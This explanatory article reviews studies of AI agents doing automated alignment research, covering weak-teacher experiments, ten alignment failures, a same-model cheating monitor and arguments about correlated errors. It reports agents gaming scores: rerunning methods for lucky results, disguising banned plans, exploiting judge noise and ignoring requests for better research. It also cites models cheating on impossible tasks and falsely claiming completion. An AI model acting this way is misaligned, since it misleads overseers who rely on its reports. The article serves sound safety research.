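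On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs against them, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was correct. These shortcuts bypassed the weak teacher, so they were useless for studying how to learn from one.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on different data didn't always expose the shortcuts either, because some also worked on the harder held-out mathematics and coding problems. The team detected and disqualified these entries, but they would have been rewarded if judged by score alone.

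### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten problems. They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model from another developer. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

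The researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed on each benchmark. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, compared with 57% for an ordinary average. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easiest one.

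According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the problem. Methods succeeded or failed based on a benchmark rather than self-critique, so a bad idea would still fail even if the agent was too confident in it.

Related models did make several other decisions, however.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Whether a method followed the rules | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the code before training |
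| How much of the gap a method closed | Benchmarks, scored by fixed rules or a model judge |
| Whether the trained model misbehaved in simulated conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge |
| Whether an agent had cheated | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the agent's records |

One of the rules forbade training on text written by the agents or any other frontier model, so that the agents would have to find real methods instead of copying Claude's behaviour into the small model. The rule also made a Claude judge less likely to favour the trained models for having learned from Claude's text. Li, Sun and colleagues found this type of bias in their experiments on preference leakage.

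The check for cheating is more exposed to shared errors, because the monitor and the agents were the same model. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a banned plan. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised, and the monitor may apply the same standards as the agents for what is acceptable.

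### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The proposals covered seven of the ten problems, and people had up to eight hours for each. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Unlike the people, the agents could repeatedly test and improve their ideas. Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human proposals per problem. The researchers acknowledge that the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, so they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

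Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. These figures are hard to compare because the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average over all six human proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

### How well the August results held up

The researchers hid one benchmark per problem from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten problems. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations that might lead another to misbehave and a judge scores the conversation. This is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour beyond the benchmarks the agents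 were optimising.

This depended on using several benchmarks. When one team of agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads), it closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Three teams that each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark also produced almost no average improvement on the others.

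Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean safer behaviour. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better under Petri than a mid-ranked one. The researchers made this comparison for only two problems, so it isn't clear how common the pattern is.

The agents improved benchmark scores, but the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. These methods passed the capability check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A fall in all ten cases suggests that the methods did reduce this ability, so Anthropic's claim that the agents improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities" is too strong.

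In another experiment, agents worked on ten safety problems at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission scored 48 but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. The best accepted submission scored 22. Chen and colleagues had anticipated excessive refusals and added a check for them. Without that check, the benchmark would have counted a less useful model as the best result.

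The experiment closest to a model family checking itself used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap, as measured by Petri audits. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit used to measure its result. A similar result on a hidden test, like those in the main experiments, would be stronger evidence that Sonnet's version is almost as safe as the released one.

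### Why errors might survive review

The two studies leave open what happens when no benchmark can show whether a result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could then produce convincing but wrong conclusions, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research.

Before deploying a new model, developers need alignment research to estimate the probability that the model is covertly pursuing its own goals. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.

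The next premise is that this estimate depends on fuzzy judgements that people make badly. Developers can't test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and patterns in the model's activations. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the new model and how much the results support one another.

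Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in automated research will be harder to find than errors in human research. One reason is that developers train agents on human approval. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Of the 50 errors that remain, 45 are subtle. If developers train the agent on the reviewer's verdicts, later work may look much cleaner while containing almost as many subtle errors, because the reviewer seldom marks the agent down for those.

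Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could see that name. Agents can produce more work than people have time to read, and might eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, so their separate studies provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

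The last premise is that trial and error won't correct these mistakes in time. In most sciences, researchers revise a wrong theory when it eventually fails a test, but in alignment the failed test could be the deployment of a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents would have to do the fuzzy tasks reliably on the first attempt, and that nobody yet has a dependable way to train them to do so.

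### Five studies by the same model

A worked example shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose a developer builds 1,000 models, of which 200 are unsafe. An agent studies each model in five ways: an honesty test, a simulated office job, a search for suspicious activations, a set of hostile prompts, and a comparison with a model trained to misbehave. For simplicity, assume that safe models always pass. Each study wrongly passes 30% of the unsafe ones.

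With only one study, 60 of the 200 unsafe models pass. If the five studies make their errors independently, the chance that all five miss an unsafe model is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. On average, fewer than one of the 200 would pass all five, and any model that passed all five would have about a 0.06% chance of being unsafe.

Now suppose that the same agent designed all five studies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. This assumption is false for one unsafe model in ten, and all five studies miss those models. Each study independently misses 22% of the other unsafe models, so its overall miss rate is still 30%. About 20 unsafe models now pass all five studies, and a model that passes has about a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, 40 times as high as before. Adding another 50 studies that relied on the same assumption would still leave about 20 unsafe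 models passing.

This doesn't require an unusually strong correlation. In the example, the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.26, the same as the average Gorbett and colleagues found for models from different families. Five human researchers could share the assumption too, but if one model designs the studies and a copy reviews them, the copy is less likely to question it.

The Anthropic studies provide some evidence that copies of one model tend to think alike. In April, when the nine agents had no assigned starting points, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. The researchers also gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. However, agents can converge on a method without sharing an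 error. These agents could see one another's results, and may have converged partly because the technique worked.

### How strong is the argument?

The weakest premise is that errors in automated research will be harder to catch than those in human research. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also contains systematic errors and that human reviewers share biases. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. These results show that models can produce misleading work, but the testers caught it. To support the premise, researchers would have to compare how many errors remain after review in human and automated work of the same kind.

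Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to test how well agents do research and check it. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with the help of agents. Researchers could also give agents the records of completed projects that are too recent to be in their training data, and see whether they reach the known results.

When combining evidence, a developer could use methods from safety engineering to map which findings depend on the same assumptions. The developer could also rely on a few decisive studies, which would make shared assumptions easier to trace. But if an agent chooses the studies, the developer has to trust its judgement of which ones matter.

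Anthropic is more optimistic, arguing that if agents discover good ways to learn from a weak teacher on crisp tasks, developers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzy ones. This would turn part of the problem into research that a benchmark can score. Developers would still need evidence that the methods carry over to fuzzy tasks, since results on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 have been mixed.

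### Inspecting the agents' work

People could also inspect how the agents reached their final score. In 2026, researchers did this for three automated alignment projects. In each, four to six Claude agents submitted findings to a shared leaderboard, typically for about 16 hours. The researchers' most useful tool was a "check-in", in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. A model judge then rated how well the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

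In the first project, the agents had to teach a model invented combinations of concepts. The score rose steadily, and the person in charge thought every agent had done useful work. The check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its experiment to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly for the held-out score. A third had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping for a lucky result.

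In the second project, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then designed harder tests and found a method that passed them. A repeat of the project had similar results. The team considered this its most successful project, which suggests that agents can do useful research without a score to optimize. But the agents' descriptions of their work became so hard to understand that people struggled to verify it.

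The third project had the least objective score. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and a model judge graded the post. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it to exploit random variation in the judge's grades. When the researchers asked for better research, the agents prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score. In a second run, one agent resumed collecting data after restarting in a fresh context, but went back to trying to maximise the score when it lost first place.

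Asking a model about its own work was therefore informative, although the team warned that the model could lie. A commenter on the findings pointed out that the questions might also influence the answers. For example, asking an agent whether it would behave differently without competition suggests that competition is a problem. The record of what the agent submitted is stronger evidence than its answers, but the answers can help people decide which parts of the record to read.

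Another commenter suggested scoring the agent's instructions instead of its finished solution. A separate agent would have to carry them out, so they would need to be clear enough for a person to follow too. This would make the work easier to inspect, though two agents from the same family might still interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way. A third suggestion was to state the goal formally so that a proof checker could judge the solution, but this works only for questions people can express formally.

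### When Claude rates Claude's contribution

Developers also use models to measure how much of their research the models do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, but the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

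No benchmark can settle who led a piece of research. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, when a person chooses the question and Claude designs and runs the experiments. A rater that slightly overstates Claude's role could considerably raise the estimated share of projects Claude led. Suppose Claude led 20 of 100 projects, and the rater recognises 18 of them but also credits Claude with 8 of the other 80. The estimate would be 26% instead of 20%.

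The low February figure is some evidence against a large constant bias. If the same raters had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of human-led work, the February estimate would have been at least about 10%. But the bias could have grown as people and models shared more of the work, because shared projects are harder to classify. The increase is therefore more convincing than the exact figure of 26%.

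The most direct way to validate the model's ratings would be to have people who know the projects rate a sample of the projects without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor measures like this one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has begun to test Anthropic's account of its progress, using extensive access to the company's internal information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't check most of METR's reasoning.

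In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.
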